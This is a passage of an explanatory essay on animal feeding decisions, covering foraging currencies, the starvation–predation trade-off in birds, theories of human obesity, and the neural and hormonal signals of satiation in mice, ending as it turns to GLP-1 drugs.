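Saving time can take a lot of energy. Norberg describes a study of kestrels in the Netherlands, which hunt either from a perch or while hanging in the air facing into the wind. Hunting in flight used about eight times as much energy per minute as hunting from a perch, but it brought in 11 times as much net energy per minute in winter and 30 times as much in summer. A bird that minimized only its hunting time would always hunt in flight. The kestrels did so for just 19% of their hunting time in winter and 32% in summer, so something other than time must have limited how much they hunted in flight.

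They may have been using a different currency, efficiency, which is the energy an animal gains divided by the energy it spends. Early foraging theorists rejected this currency. *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory* (Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues, 1994) illustrates why with a choice between gaining 2 joules by spending 1 and gaining 5 joules by spending 3. The first option is more efficient, but the second gives the animal a net gain of 2 joules instead of 1. The animal should take the second unless spending energy has some further disadvantage.

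Honeybees in the 1985 experiment by Schmid-Hempel and colleagues appeared to maximize the energy they gained per joule spent, rather than the rate at which they delivered energy to the hive. With 20-second flights between flowers and the experiment's average values, a bee that left after 19 visits, the most efficient number, would gain a net 10 joules or so for every joule spent. A bee that stayed for all 55 visits and filled its crop would gain about 8.7, but the first bee would deliver energy about a fifth more slowly.

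The two currencies predict different loads because travel and unloading take a lot of time but little energy. They took about 280 seconds per trip, as long as nearly nine flower visits, so a bee that maximizes its rate should collect a large load to make up for the lost time. The bee spent most of that time in the hive, where the researchers assumed it burns an eighth as much energy as in flight, so the energy used equals only about three and a half flower visits. A bee that maximizes efficiency therefore has less reason to collect a large load, and the nectar from each flower adds to the energy it burns on every later flight.

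When the researchers calculated a separate prediction for each of the twelve bees, only the rate model's predictions differed significantly from the actual numbers of visits. The efficiency model still fitted better when they doubled or halved the assumed metabolic rates. Its fit was loose, though, because the bees' loads varied less than it predicted, and it fitted worst when flights between flowers were long.

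The model also depends heavily on the extra energy a bee uses to carry nectar. If a loaded bee burned no more energy than an empty one, its efficiency would keep rising with every flower, and both currencies would predict a full crop. Moffatt's finding that energy use follows the flow of sugar solution, not the load, therefore seriously undermines the model. Each time the flow doubled, the bees' metabolic rate rose by about 18% and their final load by about 25%. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) observe that researchers have continued to treat efficiency as the standard currency for honeybees, though these researchers usually regard the rate of energy gain as important too.

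### What a cap on energy changes

Ydenberg and colleagues looked for conditions in which an efficient animal also ends the day with the most energy. They started with an animal that feeds itself and can digest only a limited amount a day.

Suppose that it can forage slowly, gaining 5 kJ a minute and burning 1, or fast, gaining 10 and burning 4. If it has 120 minutes and no limit on digestion, the slow method brings a net gain of 480 kJ and the fast one 720, so it should hurry. Now suppose that it can digest only 500 kJ a day. The slow method reaches that limit in 100 minutes and leaves 400 kJ after costs. The fast method reaches it in 50 minutes but leaves only 300. In general, an animal that reaches a digestive limit of K has a net gain of

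K(1 − c/b),

where b is the energy it gains per minute and c is the energy it burns per minute. This is largest when b/c, the efficiency, is largest. In the example the two methods break even at a limit of 800 kJ. Above that, the fast method is better.

A fixed rate of energy use did not change the best time to leave a patch. A limit like this does not change it either if the animal burns energy at the same rate whatever it does, because saving energy is then the same as saving time. The limit does affect the best time to leave when some activities burn energy faster than others, as flying with a full crop does in the 1985 model.

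The case for efficiency is stronger for an animal that carries food to its young or to a store, which Ydenberg and colleagues call provisioning. Digestion doesn't directly limit how much it can deliver, because it doesn't eat that food. But it can't keep burning more energy each day than it can digest, and it uses some of that energy to find its own meals. Suppose that a parent bird has 320 kJ a day left for deliveries after finding its own food. With the slow method it brings its chicks 5 kJ for every kilojoule it burns, or 1,600 kJ. With the fast method it brings 2.5 kJ for every kilojoule, or 800 kJ. The slow method takes 320 minutes and the fast one 80, but the parent can't use the spare time for more fast deliveries because it has no energy left for them.

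If time runs out first, the best method depends on how quickly the parent can feed itself, because it needs time to replace the energy it burns on deliveries. If it replaces energy at a net 4 kJ a minute, it can spend 80% of the day on deliveries with the slow method and only 50% with the fast one, but the fast method still delivers more, averaging 5 kJ a minute over the whole day against 4 kJ for the slow method. At a net 1 kJ a minute, the slow method delivers more, averaging 2.5 kJ against 2 kJ. The two methods deliver equally at a net 2 kJ a minute. Below that rate, the parent should save energy even though time is its limit.

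This gives a plausible reason why efficiency has predicted behaviour well in several studies. The honeybees were provisioning, and so were the black terns and Lapland longspurs, two kinds of bird that flew at the most efficient speed while feeding their young. Ydenberg and colleagues also cite evidence that male kestrels feeding a brood routinely spend as much energy as they can sustain, which could explain why they spend so much of their hunting time on a perch. But the researchers could not tell whether the animals in the foraging studies were short of energy, short of time or neither. They proposed changing how quickly a provisioning animal can feed itself, and predicted that the animal would shift from the efficient strategy towards the fastest one as feeding itself became easier.

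Schmid-Hempel and colleagues proposed that honeybees have a lifetime limit on the energy they can spend flying. A bird's daily limit renews itself, so a bird that stays well below it today loses nothing by flying hard. If a worker bee's limit covers her whole life, energy she spends on an easy day is no longer available later, and she should be economical on every trip. Schmid-Hempel and T. Wolf also suggested that an animal's risk of dying rises with the energy it spends, which would make working harder dangerous even for an animal with plenty of time and food.

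## Predators as a limit on fat and feeding

An animal with spare time, room in its gut and food within reach may still do best to stop feeding, because feeding can get it killed. Danger is one of the factors in Joel Brown's rule for leaving a seed tray, and it raises the giving-up density. It also affects how much an animal should eat over days and weeks, because eating more than it burns adds fat, which can also be dangerous.

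Fat helps animals survive when food is short. A great tit, which weighs about 18 grams, builds up fat during a winter's day and burns it overnight. A larger reserve would let it survive longer without food. *Body mass change strategies in blackbirds Turdus merula*, using records of 17,000 birds, found that blackbirds were heavier when days were short and temperatures low, as expected if fat protects them from starving. But small birds often carry less fat than they could. Gosler, in *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*, describes the great tit's reserves as optimized rather than maximized.

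Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, give two reasons why fat might get an animal killed. A heavier animal may be less agile when a predator attacks. It also burns more energy, so it has to feed for longer, which gives predators more chances to catch it. Biologists call the balance between fat's protection against starvation and the danger of getting and carrying it the starvation–predation trade-off.

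### An animal that can starve or be eaten

In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) modelled this trade-off to find out when an animal should stop feeding. At each time step, the animal has an energy reserve between zero and the most its body can hold. It burns some of this energy, and burns more if it is fat. If the reserve reaches zero, the animal starves.

At each step the animal either forages or rests in a refuge, where it finds no food and no predator can reach it. When it forages, it has a 40% chance of finding a food item, which may be small, medium or large, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a predator attacks. A predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with a full reserve as one with an empty reserve.

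The animal can base its choice on its reserve and on what it is already doing. It can't tell whether the next step will bring food or a predator, so it needs a rule that works well on average. The optimal rule minimizes the total death rate from starvation and predation over an indefinite future. Food has value in this model only to the extent that it prevents deaths.

The best rule was a single threshold. With these numbers, the animal should forage whenever its reserve is at or below 19 units and rest whenever it is above. A large meal can take the reserve well past 19, and a run of bad luck can take it far below. A population following this rule therefore includes both fat and thin animals, and a fat animal may soon become thin.

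### Why too little fat costs more than too much

Higginson and his co-authors also calculated how animals would fare with thresholds other than 19. Survival fell much faster as the threshold dropped below the best value than as it rose above it, because long runs without food are much rarer than short ones. An animal that finds food in 40% of steps has about a 7.8% chance of finding nothing in five steps in a row. For ten steps the chance is 0.6%, and for fifteen it is 0.05%. If one unit of fat lasts one step, each extra unit removes 40% of the remaining starvation risk. The first few units therefore reduce the risk a great deal and later ones hardly at all, while the danger from predators keeps rising at a fairly steady rate.

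A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided the result is. Suppose an animal with n units of fat has a 0.6ⁿ chance of starving over some period, and each unit adds 0.3 percentage points to its chance of being eaten.

| Units of fat | Risk of starving | Risk of being eaten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.5% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
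| 13 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 15 | 0.05% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The best reserve is 10 units, because an eleventh would raise the risk from predators more than it would lower the risk of starvation. A shortfall of five units adds 5.7 percentage points to the total risk, while an excess of five adds only 0.9.

At the best level of fat reserves, most deaths are from predators, because the animal carries enough fat to make starvation rare. The same was true in all the realistic versions of the 2016 model. So the rarity of starvation doesn't show that it has had little effect on how animals feed. Higginson and colleagues conclude that counting famine deaths therefore can't settle the long argument over whether famines shaped human fatness. The asymmetry remained when they added famines of various lengths, and when they made the danger from predators rise steeply with fat.

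It also means that natural selection acts only weakly against carrying too much fat. Mutations that impair the brake on eating can persist in a population, and a strong stimulus such as a sweet taste may easily override that brake.

### With no predators

With the danger of foraging set to zero, the threshold became very high, and starvation almost never happened. Foraging in this model burns no more energy than resting, as with the equal energy use in the marginal value theorem, so saving energy gives the animal no reason to choose one over the other. The refuge is worth visiting only because it is safe, so if foraging is just as safe, the animal may as well go on gathering.

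In the simplified calculation, if each unit of fat adds only a tenth as much danger, the best reserve rises from 10 units to 15. Each further tenfold cut in that danger adds another four or five units. If fat adds no danger, every extra unit still slightly reduces the risk of starving, so the animal should store as much as its body can hold.

In the 2016 model, if food never runs short, the best reserve is the smallest one that keeps the animal alive. The animal therefore gathers a surplus because its food is uncertain, and stops because gathering and carrying the surplus is dangerous.

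### Great tits and sparrowhawks

Organochlorine pesticides severely reduced Britain's sparrowhawks in the 1960s, and their numbers recovered quickly after the government restricted the chemicals. This created a natural experiment. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (1995), Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins compared these changes with the body mass of British great tits since 1950. They found that the two were linked, and that individual tits had adjusted their own weight, so the link was not simply due to hawks removing the heavier birds.

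*Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* (Furness and Robinson, 2018) adds to the earlier result by showing that great tits became lighter in particular regions at the same time as sparrowhawks returned there. A change that affected the whole country at once, such as milder winters, would not produce that pattern.

Their own study gives less support to the idea that hawks are the main influence. They analysed more than 900,000 captures of great tits, blue tits and coal tits between 1965 and 2017. Great tits caught in December and January became lighter by about 0.019 grams a year, or about a gram (5% of their weight) over the whole period. Part of this decline is an artefact, because in later years volunteers tended to catch birds earlier in the day, before they had finished feeding. When the researchers looked only at young blue tits caught at noon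 in January, the decline in that group was about a quarter smaller.

Tits were lighter in years with more sparrowhawks, but the effect was tiny. A rise of one standard deviation in hawk numbers went with a fall of about 0.004 standard deviations in body mass, compared with about 0.09 for the same rise in temperature. The birds also became lighter over the years, a trend that neither factor explained. The researchers suspect that people were putting out more food in gardens, which would reduce the birds' need for large reserves. In *Not-so-great tits*, López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues attribute a long-term fall in adult mass in one wild population to the conditions in which the birds grew up.

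These figures weaken the case for a large national effect more than they weaken the 1995 result. Furness and Robinson had only one hawk figure a year for the whole of England, so they could not detect the regional timing. Their hawk data also began in 1974, after the crash. Their model implies that the effect of hawks was nearly five times as strong in 1980 as in 2000, though even in 1980 it was only about a sixth as strong as the effect of temperature. Their finding that tits' weight responded less to temperature when hawks were scarce does fit the trade-off closely, since a bird should gain little from shedding fat when nothing is hunting it.

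### Frightened birds

Experiments can separate the effect of predators from that of weather. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk in the great tit* (2005) describes an experiment that used scales to identify and weigh wild great tits automatically, then exposed the birds to model sparrowhawks. After the exposure, the tits put on weight later in the day. A bird that gains weight in the morning has reserves if food runs short in the afternoon, but it is heavier for more of the hours when hawks can catch it.

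Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, tested larger birds. They kept 42 common teal and 28 tufted ducks in outdoor aviaries with unlimited food. During three separate weeks that winter, they drove a radio-controlled car at some of the groups until the birds took off. They did this for 15 minutes, either two or four times a day.

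| Ducks | Disturbances a day | Average weight lost in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Teal | None | 19 g |
| Teal | Two | 45 g |
| Teal | Four | 57 g |
| Tufted ducks | None | 36 g |
| Tufted ducks | Four | 117 g |

The undisturbed ducks probably lost weight because the researchers had to catch them to weigh them. The disturbed ducks ate less during the week and went back to normal afterwards. They had plenty of time to feed, since the car took up at most an hour of the morning and both species feed mainly at night. The effort of taking off doesn't explain the loss either, because tufted ducks made the most escape flights in the third week of disturbance but lost the most weight in the first.

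The ducks that were heaviest for their wing size at the start lost the most weight. Disturbed ducks of each species finished at about the same weight per square centimetre of wing, even when they had made different numbers of flights, which suggests that they were adjusting to a target. They were still about 50% heavier than ducks that had used up their reserves, so they were in little danger of starving. In experiments like this one, ducks lose 6–16% of their weight, but small songbirds lose only 2–5%. Zimmer and colleagues think this is because a songbird stores little more than it needs for the coming night, while a duck carries enough for a cold spell and can spare some of it.

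The experiment did not test whether lighter ducks escape better. The researchers calculated the improvement from formulas in which the power a bird has for flight, relative to the power it needs, rises as its weight falls, so any duck that loses 16% of its weight gains about 9% on this measure. *Loss of body mass under predation risk*, a study of lizards, shows that an animal can become thinner when predators are around without becoming harder to catch. Alarmed lizards with plenty of food ate less and lost weight, but they were no faster and had no more endurance when attacked. When food was limited, both alarmed and undisturbed lizards ate nearly as much as they could, but the alarmed ones still lost more weight, which the study attributes partly to stress. *Mass-dependent predation and metabolic expenditure in wintering birds* also notes that, in the studies then available, extra weight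 had only a small effect on a bird's risk of being caught.

Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, found that neither predator threats nor food shortage changed the weight of 56 captive great tits. They exposed the birds to about five days of cardboard falcons, stuffed hawks and stoats, alarm calls and people chasing them. In a separate treatment they halved the birds' food, then cut it to a quarter. When food was short, the birds used about 7% less energy at rest, so they had another way of guarding against starvation besides storing fat. Broggi and Nilsson suggest that the birds may have responded in opposite ways to different kinds of predator. They also weighed the birds after dusk, so they would have missed a delay in weight gain like the one in the 2005 experiment.

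### When danger makes animals fatter

Predators can also interrupt feeding. A bird that expects to spend part of the day hiding has a less reliable food supply, so a larger reserve is more valuable to it. The 2016 model leaves this out, because its predators affect an animal only by killing it.

MacLeod (2015), in *Experimentally induced reversal of a predator risk effect under changing environmental conditions*, found that wild great tits lost weight when model sparrowhawks flew near them in harsh midwinter weather, when nights were long and there was little time to feed, but gained weight when this happened in milder conditions. The opposite might be expected if insurance against starvation matters most in the cold. The tits may lose weight in midwinter because they already carry their largest reserves then, and so have the most to shed. Many other small British birds also seem to become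 heavier when predators are more common.

Predation risk therefore reduces an animal's reserves if it mainly makes fat dangerous to carry, but can increase them if it mainly makes the next meal uncertain.

### One threshold or two

The trade-off has drawn most attention in arguments about human obesity. The traditional view is that the body has a set point for fat and, like a thermostat, adjusts hunger and energy use to return to it. Speakman and Elmquist think this view fits people badly. Americans often gain 0.3 to 0.5 kg over the holidays and never lose it, although a set point should bring their weight back down.

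In the dual intervention point model, the body resists losing fat below a lower limit and gaining fat above an upper one, and does nothing in between. The lower limit protects against running out of energy, which John Speakman now thinks happened mostly during illness rather than famine. The upper limit protected our ancestors from predators.

Speakman argues that this upper limit has weakened in humans. Three or four million years ago, our ancestors weighed 25 to 35 kg and lived among many large predators. By about two million years ago, early members of our genus were about twice as heavy, lived in larger groups and had weapons and fire, and many of the predators were dying out. Mutations that raised the upper limit no longer got people killed, so they built up at random, more in some families than in others. When food became plentiful, people with high limits became obese and people with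 low ones stayed lean. Speakman calls this the drifty gene hypothesis, in contrast to James Neel's 1962 thrifty gene hypothesis, which holds that famines favoured genes for storing fat.

Drift explains why fewer than 40% of Americans are obese, which is puzzling if genes for fatness were a lifesaving advantage. It also fits the genetic evidence fairly well. Wang and Speakman looked for signs of past selection in 112 genes linked to obesity and found them in five, no more than in a random set of genes. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*, reply that one good example would be enough to show that thrifty genes exist, and they describe a strong candidate from a 2020 study. But one gene would explain little of the variation among people.

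Speakman also calculated how body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) would be distributed after two million years of drift. The result roughly matched real populations but included too many extremely obese people. He assumed that one major gene accounts for a difference of 8 points. Replacing that gene with 20 minor ones greatly reduces the predicted number of extremely obese people, while using 160 minor ones raises it far above the original estimate. Because the result depends so much on this assumption, the match is weak evidence for drift.

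Higginson and colleagues challenged the idea of two separate limits with their 2016 model. They ask why a body should be indifferent to how much fat it carries between the limits, since its reserve today affects its chances of starving or being eaten tomorrow. They could find only one good reason for two thresholds: switching between activities is itself dangerous, for example because the animal has to cross open ground to reach its food. In that case, the animal should forage until its fat reaches the upper threshold, then rest until its fat falls to the lower one.

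Both thresholds in this version depend on both dangers. When the researchers made predators less dangerous, both thresholds rose by about the same amount. In this model, early humans who became safer from predators should all have become fatter, with about as much variation as before, whereas Speakman's account requires the lower limit to stay fixed while the upper one spreads out. The researchers also reran Speakman's genetic calculation with both limits drifting, and the result no longer matched real populations. They add that none of the papers Speakman cites shows that any animal has two limits, and that being very fat would still have made it harder to hunt or compete for mates.

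Speakman and Elmquist reply that the thresholds move together only because of the assumptions in that model. Speakman's own models suggest that, over a wide range of fatness, the risk of starvation falls with added fat about as much as the risk of predation rises, so selection only weakly favours one level over another.

The simplified calculation above suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose that selection can't act on differences in risk smaller than half a percentage point. With the original danger from predators, the best reserve is 10 units, but any reserve from 8 to 13 is about as good. If the danger falls to a tenth of that level, the best reserve rises to 15 units, as the 2016 model implies. The acceptable range becomes 10 to 33 units, so its upper end rises much more than its lower end. People could therefore have come to vary widely in fatness after escaping their predators,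 even if the body never had a separate upper limit. The finding that selection acts only weakly against excess fat supports this version of Speakman's explanation, but it doesn't show that the body has two intervention points.

The evidence from people is not decisive for either model. Free drift between two limits does not easily explain why some people stay the same weight for years, and a fixed set point does not easily explain why others never lose the weight they gain over the holidays. The two-limit model would be more convincing if researchers knew how the body enforces the upper limit, but according to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, this is completely unknown. More is known about the lower limit. When a person loses fat, levels of the hormone leptin fall, and the brain responds by increasing hunger and reducing energy use.

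## Hormonal and neural signals that end feeding in mammals

In mammals, nerves, hormones and several groups of brain cells reduce the motivation to find and eat food as the animal gets more of it. Biologists call this change satiation. Some of these signals act within seconds, and others take minutes or hours. Most of the evidence comes from mice, because researchers can alter a single kind of mouse brain cell so that it glows when active or can be switched on with light.

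### Hunger neurons and satiety neurons

Many of the signals converge on the arcuate nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. The blood-brain barrier is more permeable there, so hormones and nutrients in the blood can act on arcuate neurons directly, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating*.

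Two kinds of arcuate neuron have opposite effects on eating. AgRP neurons, named after the agouti-related protein they release, become more active when an animal is short of energy, and they promote eating and the search for food. Recently fed mice eat voraciously if an experimenter activates these neurons. POMC neurons, named after the protein pro-opiomelanocortin, become more active when an animal has energy to spare, and they reduce eating. Both kinds influence cells that have melanocortin receptors. A product of POMC neurons activates these receptors, and AgRP blocks them. Speakman and Elmquist note that mutations in one of these receptors may be the most common single-gene cause of human obesity. They also report that adult mice starve if they lose their AgRP neurons, whereas mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally.

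Besides increasing appetite, AgRP neurons in mice lower energy use, dull pain during extreme hunger and make the animals more willing to take risks for food. Under Joel Brown's rule for leaving a seed tray, danger counts for less when an animal is hungry, and these neurons probably help produce this effect.

### Before the first bite

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded AgRP and POMC neurons in awake mice, using a protein that glows more brightly as the cells fire and an optical fibre to collect the light. When mice that had gone a night without food received a pellet of chow, the glow from the AgRP neurons fell by 37% within five minutes, mostly in the first half minute, while POMC neurons became more active. By the first bite, 96% of the change in the AgRP neurons had already happened. Most researchers had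 long thought that these neurons quietened gradually as a meal raised the levels of nutrients and hormones in the blood.

The signal dropped before the mouse bit the food, so nutrients can't have caused the drop. Novelty doesn't explain it either, since a rubber stopper the size of a pellet had little effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in hungry mice and by 24% in well-fed mice, which showed no response to chow. Peanut butter that the mice could smell but not see or reach had a much smaller effect, which disappeared within eight minutes. When the researchers took chow away after two minutes, the neurons took several minutes to become active again. Glowing proteins are an indirect measure, but *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* recorded the cells' electrical activity and also found opposite changes in the two types of neuron.

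Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a prediction, in which the neurons' activity moves in advance to roughly the level it would reach after the meal. They suggest that this stops an animal searching once it has found food. Digestion is too slow to stop the search in time. Sun and colleagues estimate that a human stomach takes four to six hours to empty after a balanced meal, so an animal that kept gathering until it had absorbed its food would gather far too much.

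Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger*, found that the further AgRP activity fell when mice detected chow, the more they ate in the next 20 minutes. The size of the drop accounted for about a third of the variation in how much they ate. Mice made ill with a bacterial toxin showed a much smaller drop and ate 0.10 grams instead of 0.57.

These results are puzzling because the neurons that drive eating are nearly silent during the meal. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* showed that the neurons' effect outlasts their activity. One minute of artificial stimulation before food arrived made mice eat more, and after 30 to 60 minutes of stimulation they ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. A mouse that finds food therefore stops searching but stays hungry enough to eat.

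### What the gut adds

The body prepares for food before it arrives, by releasing saliva, digestive enzymes and some insulin. When the animal swallows, receptors in the throat trigger a reflex that relaxes the stomach. The pressure there falls briefly, then rises as food accumulates. Stretch receptors in the stomach wall respond to the rising tension, and the vagus nerve carries their signals to the brainstem.

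Some partly digested food soon passes into the small intestine. Cells in its lining detect nutrients and release hormones, including cholecystokinin (CCK), serotonin, peptide YY (PYY) and glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1). Some stimulate the vagus nerve, and some reach the brain through the blood.

Beutler and colleagues put food directly into the stomachs of mice through a tube to separate these signals from the sight, smell and taste of food. A liquid diet quietened AgRP neurons within five minutes, and the effect lasted after the infusion stopped. The same volume of water had no effect, so stretching the stomach is not enough to quieten these neurons. Sugar, fat and protein all quietened them, and stronger solutions did so more, roughly in proportion to their calories. Sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, did not quieten them.

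The researchers then injected hungry mice with the hormones one at a time.

| Signal | When its effect on AgRP neurons was greatest | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| CCK | About 3 minutes | Briefly |
| Serotonin | About 7 minutes | Briefly |
| PYY | About 23 minutes | Longer |

Together, CCK and PYY had the combined effect of each alone, which was both fast and lasting. GLP-1 and leptin had no immediate effect, though leptin changed the neurons' activity over several hours.

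Signals from the gut therefore confirm or correct the brain's prediction that food is coming. When hungry mice could see and smell caged chocolate but not eat it, the activity of their AgRP neurons fell within five minutes but had largely recovered by 20 minutes. When the mice could eat the chocolate, the activity stayed low even after the researchers took it away.

### Taste and the brainstem

Most nerve signals from the gut first enter the brain at the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the brainstem. In the textbook account, signals from the stomach and intestine build up there during a meal until the animal stops eating. Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, using two kinds of neuron that reduce eating.

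When food went straight into the stomach, the activity of PRLH neurons, which make prolactin-releasing hormone, rose over many minutes with the amount infused, matching the textbook account. When mice drank the same food, the neurons instead responded within seconds of the first lick and quietened soon after the last, regardless of how much the mice had already swallowed. Taste drove much of this response. Sucralose in the mouth activated the neurons about as strongly as sugar did, and the neurons responded only weakly to sugar in mice with a genetic defect in taste.

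The researchers then used light to switch on the PRLH neurons whenever a mouse was licking. The mice averaged 23 licks per bout instead of 111, but started drinking just as often. Switching the neurons on between bouts had no effect, even with ten times as many pulses of light. These neurons seem to slow eating, while the other kind, GCG neurons, helps to end the meal. GCG neurons, which make GLP-1 in the brain, responded when the gut stretched, tracked how much the mouse had eaten and reduced eating for tens of minutes.

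Ly, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, extended the recordings to a much larger class of brainstem neurons, which includes every type there known to reduce eating. The typical neuron took 97 seconds to respond when a liquid diet went straight into the stomach and about 5 seconds when the mouse drank the same amount. Of the neurons that responded to drinking, 70% were active only while the mouse had access to the drink. A few stayed active or became active afterwards, as neurons that respond to food in the gut would. Ly, Yi and colleagues conclude that signals from the mouth and throat, not the gut, cause most of the activity in this area during a meal.

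Gut signals still matter. In the same study, fat in the stomach made mice eat less afterwards, and a drug that blocks CCK receptors removed the effect. A few neurons that stay active for a long time might matter more for ending a meal than many that respond to each lick.

Researchers also disagree over whether tasting food makes it more filling. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* describes people on feeding tubes who need to chew food to feel satisfied, even if they don't swallow it, and rats that still show a good deal of satiation when food drains out of their stomachs. But mice in the 2025 experiments ate less after receiving a fat emulsion directly into the stomach than after drinking the same amount. The researchers found no difference in how much fat remained in the stomach or reached each part of the intestine. The mice may have eaten more after drinking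 the emulsion because tasting food reduces the brainstem's response to the gut.

### The search for neurons that end a meal

A Columbia University press release, *These Neurons Send Order to Stop Eating*, describes a promising candidate, a group of CCK-producing neurons that Srikanta Chowdhury, Alexander Nectow and their colleagues found in the dorsal raphe nucleus, another part of the brainstem. When the researchers activated these neurons with light, mice ate much smaller meals. The mice slowed down gradually before they stopped eating, and stronger stimulation made them stop sooner. A hormone that increases appetite silenced the neurons, and a drug that mimics GLP-1 activated them. In a commentary on the work, *Deep mining in the dorsal raphe*, Röhrdanz, Wulff and Balueva (2025) emphasize the range of signals that affect these cells: the mere presence of food, stretch and nutrients in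 the gut, and hormones in the blood.

An experiment like this shows that activating a group of neurons can end a meal, but not that those neurons end meals in normal life. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* found that mice became full normally without a different group, the CGRP neurons. Only about 20% of these cells responded to eating, and the response was brief. Researchers had previously concluded that CGRP neurons end meals, because their activity rose slowly during feeding and hungry mice ate larger meals without them. The brainstem's own GLP-1 neurons, by contrast, do set the size of meals in mice, as Jiang, Skoug and colleagues (2026) found in *Brainstem GLP-1 neurons modulate physiological satiation and drive sustained weight loss*.

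Several separate systems seem able to stop a meal, which would explain why researchers keep finding new ones and why removing one often makes little difference.

### Mice with a shared blood supply

Even with signals that end each meal, a mouse could get fat if its meals were slightly too large or too frequent. The search for a signal that tracks body fat began with parabiosis, an operation that joins two animals along their sides so that they share some blood. In 1959 Romaine Hervey joined pairs of rats and damaged part of the hypothalamus in one of each pair. The damaged rat overate and became obese. Its partner apparently ate less and became very thin, as if something in the obese rat's blood had suppressed its appetite.

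Douglas Coleman used the same operation at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine to study two kinds of mutant mice, *ob/ob* and *db/db*. Both ate far too much and became extremely obese, and they looked identical on the same genetic background. Coleman (2010) describes what happened to each pair in *A historical perspective on leptin*.

| Mice in the pair | Result |
|---|---|
| *db/db* and normal | The normal mouse stopped eating and starved. The *db/db* mouse kept overeating. |
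| *db/db* and *ob/ob* | The *ob/ob* mouse stopped eating, lost fat and died within weeks. The *db/db* mouse gained weight. |
| *ob/ob* and normal | The *ob/ob* mouse gained weight more slowly. Both lived until the experiment ended. |
| Normal and normal | Both stayed healthy but had less fat than single mice. |

When the normal mice kept dying, Coleman first suspected clumsy surgery. He also worried that the heavier *db/db* mouse was dragging its partner away from the food, but pairing it with an *ob/ob* mouse of about the same weight removed this concern. Coleman concluded that normal mice make a substance that reduces eating. *db/db* mice make too much of this substance but cannot respond to it, while *ob/ob* mice respond to it but do not make it.

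Coleman's evidence for this was limited. Harris notes in *Douglas Coleman's Parabiosis Studies in Obese and Diabetic Mice* that Coleman could not measure how much each partner ate, recorded the pairs' food intake only three times, and inspected their body fat without weighing it. But his conclusion held up when Harris repeated the key pairing in 1999. The *ob/ob* mice that shared blood with *db/db* mice lost 60% of their body fat in 18 days.

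Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the missing substance in 1994, a hormone that fat tissue makes. Friedman named it leptin, from the Greek for "thin". A year later another group found the leptin receptor, and *db/db* mice lack a working version of it. Leptin injections made *ob/ob* mice slim and had no effect on *db/db* mice, as Coleman's reasoning implied.

### An alarm more than a ceiling

A few people are born unable to make leptin, and they are intensely hungry from early childhood. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* describes two of them, aged 27 and 24, whose doctors gave them manufactured leptin for a year. The older sister's body mass index fell from 59 to 38, a loss of more than a third of her weight, and the younger sister's fell from 60 to 48. Both began to menstruate again. Two patients with no control group would normally be weak evidence,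 but adults this obese rarely lose so much weight without treatment.

Most people with obesity already have high levels of leptin, and giving them more has far less effect than it does in people who lack the hormone. *Recombinant Leptin for Weight Loss in Obese and Lean Adults* (Heymsfield, Greenberg and colleagues, 1999) describes a randomized trial of increasing doses. According to early figures from Amgen, the company developing leptin as a drug, published in BioCentury's *Leptin*, the eight obese patients on the highest dose lost an average of 15.6 pounds (about 7 kg) in six months, or about 5% compared with placebo.

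Many researchers therefore see leptin mainly as a signal of falling reserves. A fall in leptin increases hunger, reduces energy use and can stop an animal reproducing, all of which help it through a shortage. A rise above the usual level has little effect. This asymmetry fits the finding by Higginson and colleagues that a shortfall of fat is much worse for an animal than an equal excess.

The other explanation is leptin resistance. On this view, high leptin would normally restrain eating, but the brain of an obese person responds to it less than it should. Speakman and Elmquist object that researchers need this idea only if they assume the body defends a set point. If leptin mainly protects against loss of fat, a weak response to extra leptin is normal. But they also cite evidence that lowering leptin in obese animals makes them more sensitive to it, which suggests that some resistance does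 develop.

Other evidence also suggests that extra leptin mainly affects fat and has little lasting effect on appetite. Normal animals given continuous leptin eat less for a while, then return to their usual intake at a lower weight. In experiments Harris describes, researchers overfed one of a pair of joined rats, and its partner lost a lot of fat but hardly ate less.

Coleman's first pairing is harder to explain with the alarm account. The normal mice starved despite having plenty of food, but a signal that works only when reserves fall should not have stopped them eating. Either the very high levels of leptin in *db/db* blood can suppress eating, or the blood also carried something else that does. Researchers are now looking for a separate signal that reduces appetite after overfeeding.

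The signals that limit a single meal can weaken too. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports that these neurons respond less to fat in obese mice. Sun and colleagues describe similar damage in the vagus nerve after a long period on a high-fat diet.

### Strengthening the signal with drugs

GLP-1 drugs are a test of what happens when a satiety signal becomes stronger while food stays plentiful. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, but semaglutide, a modified version, lasts long enough for weekly injections.

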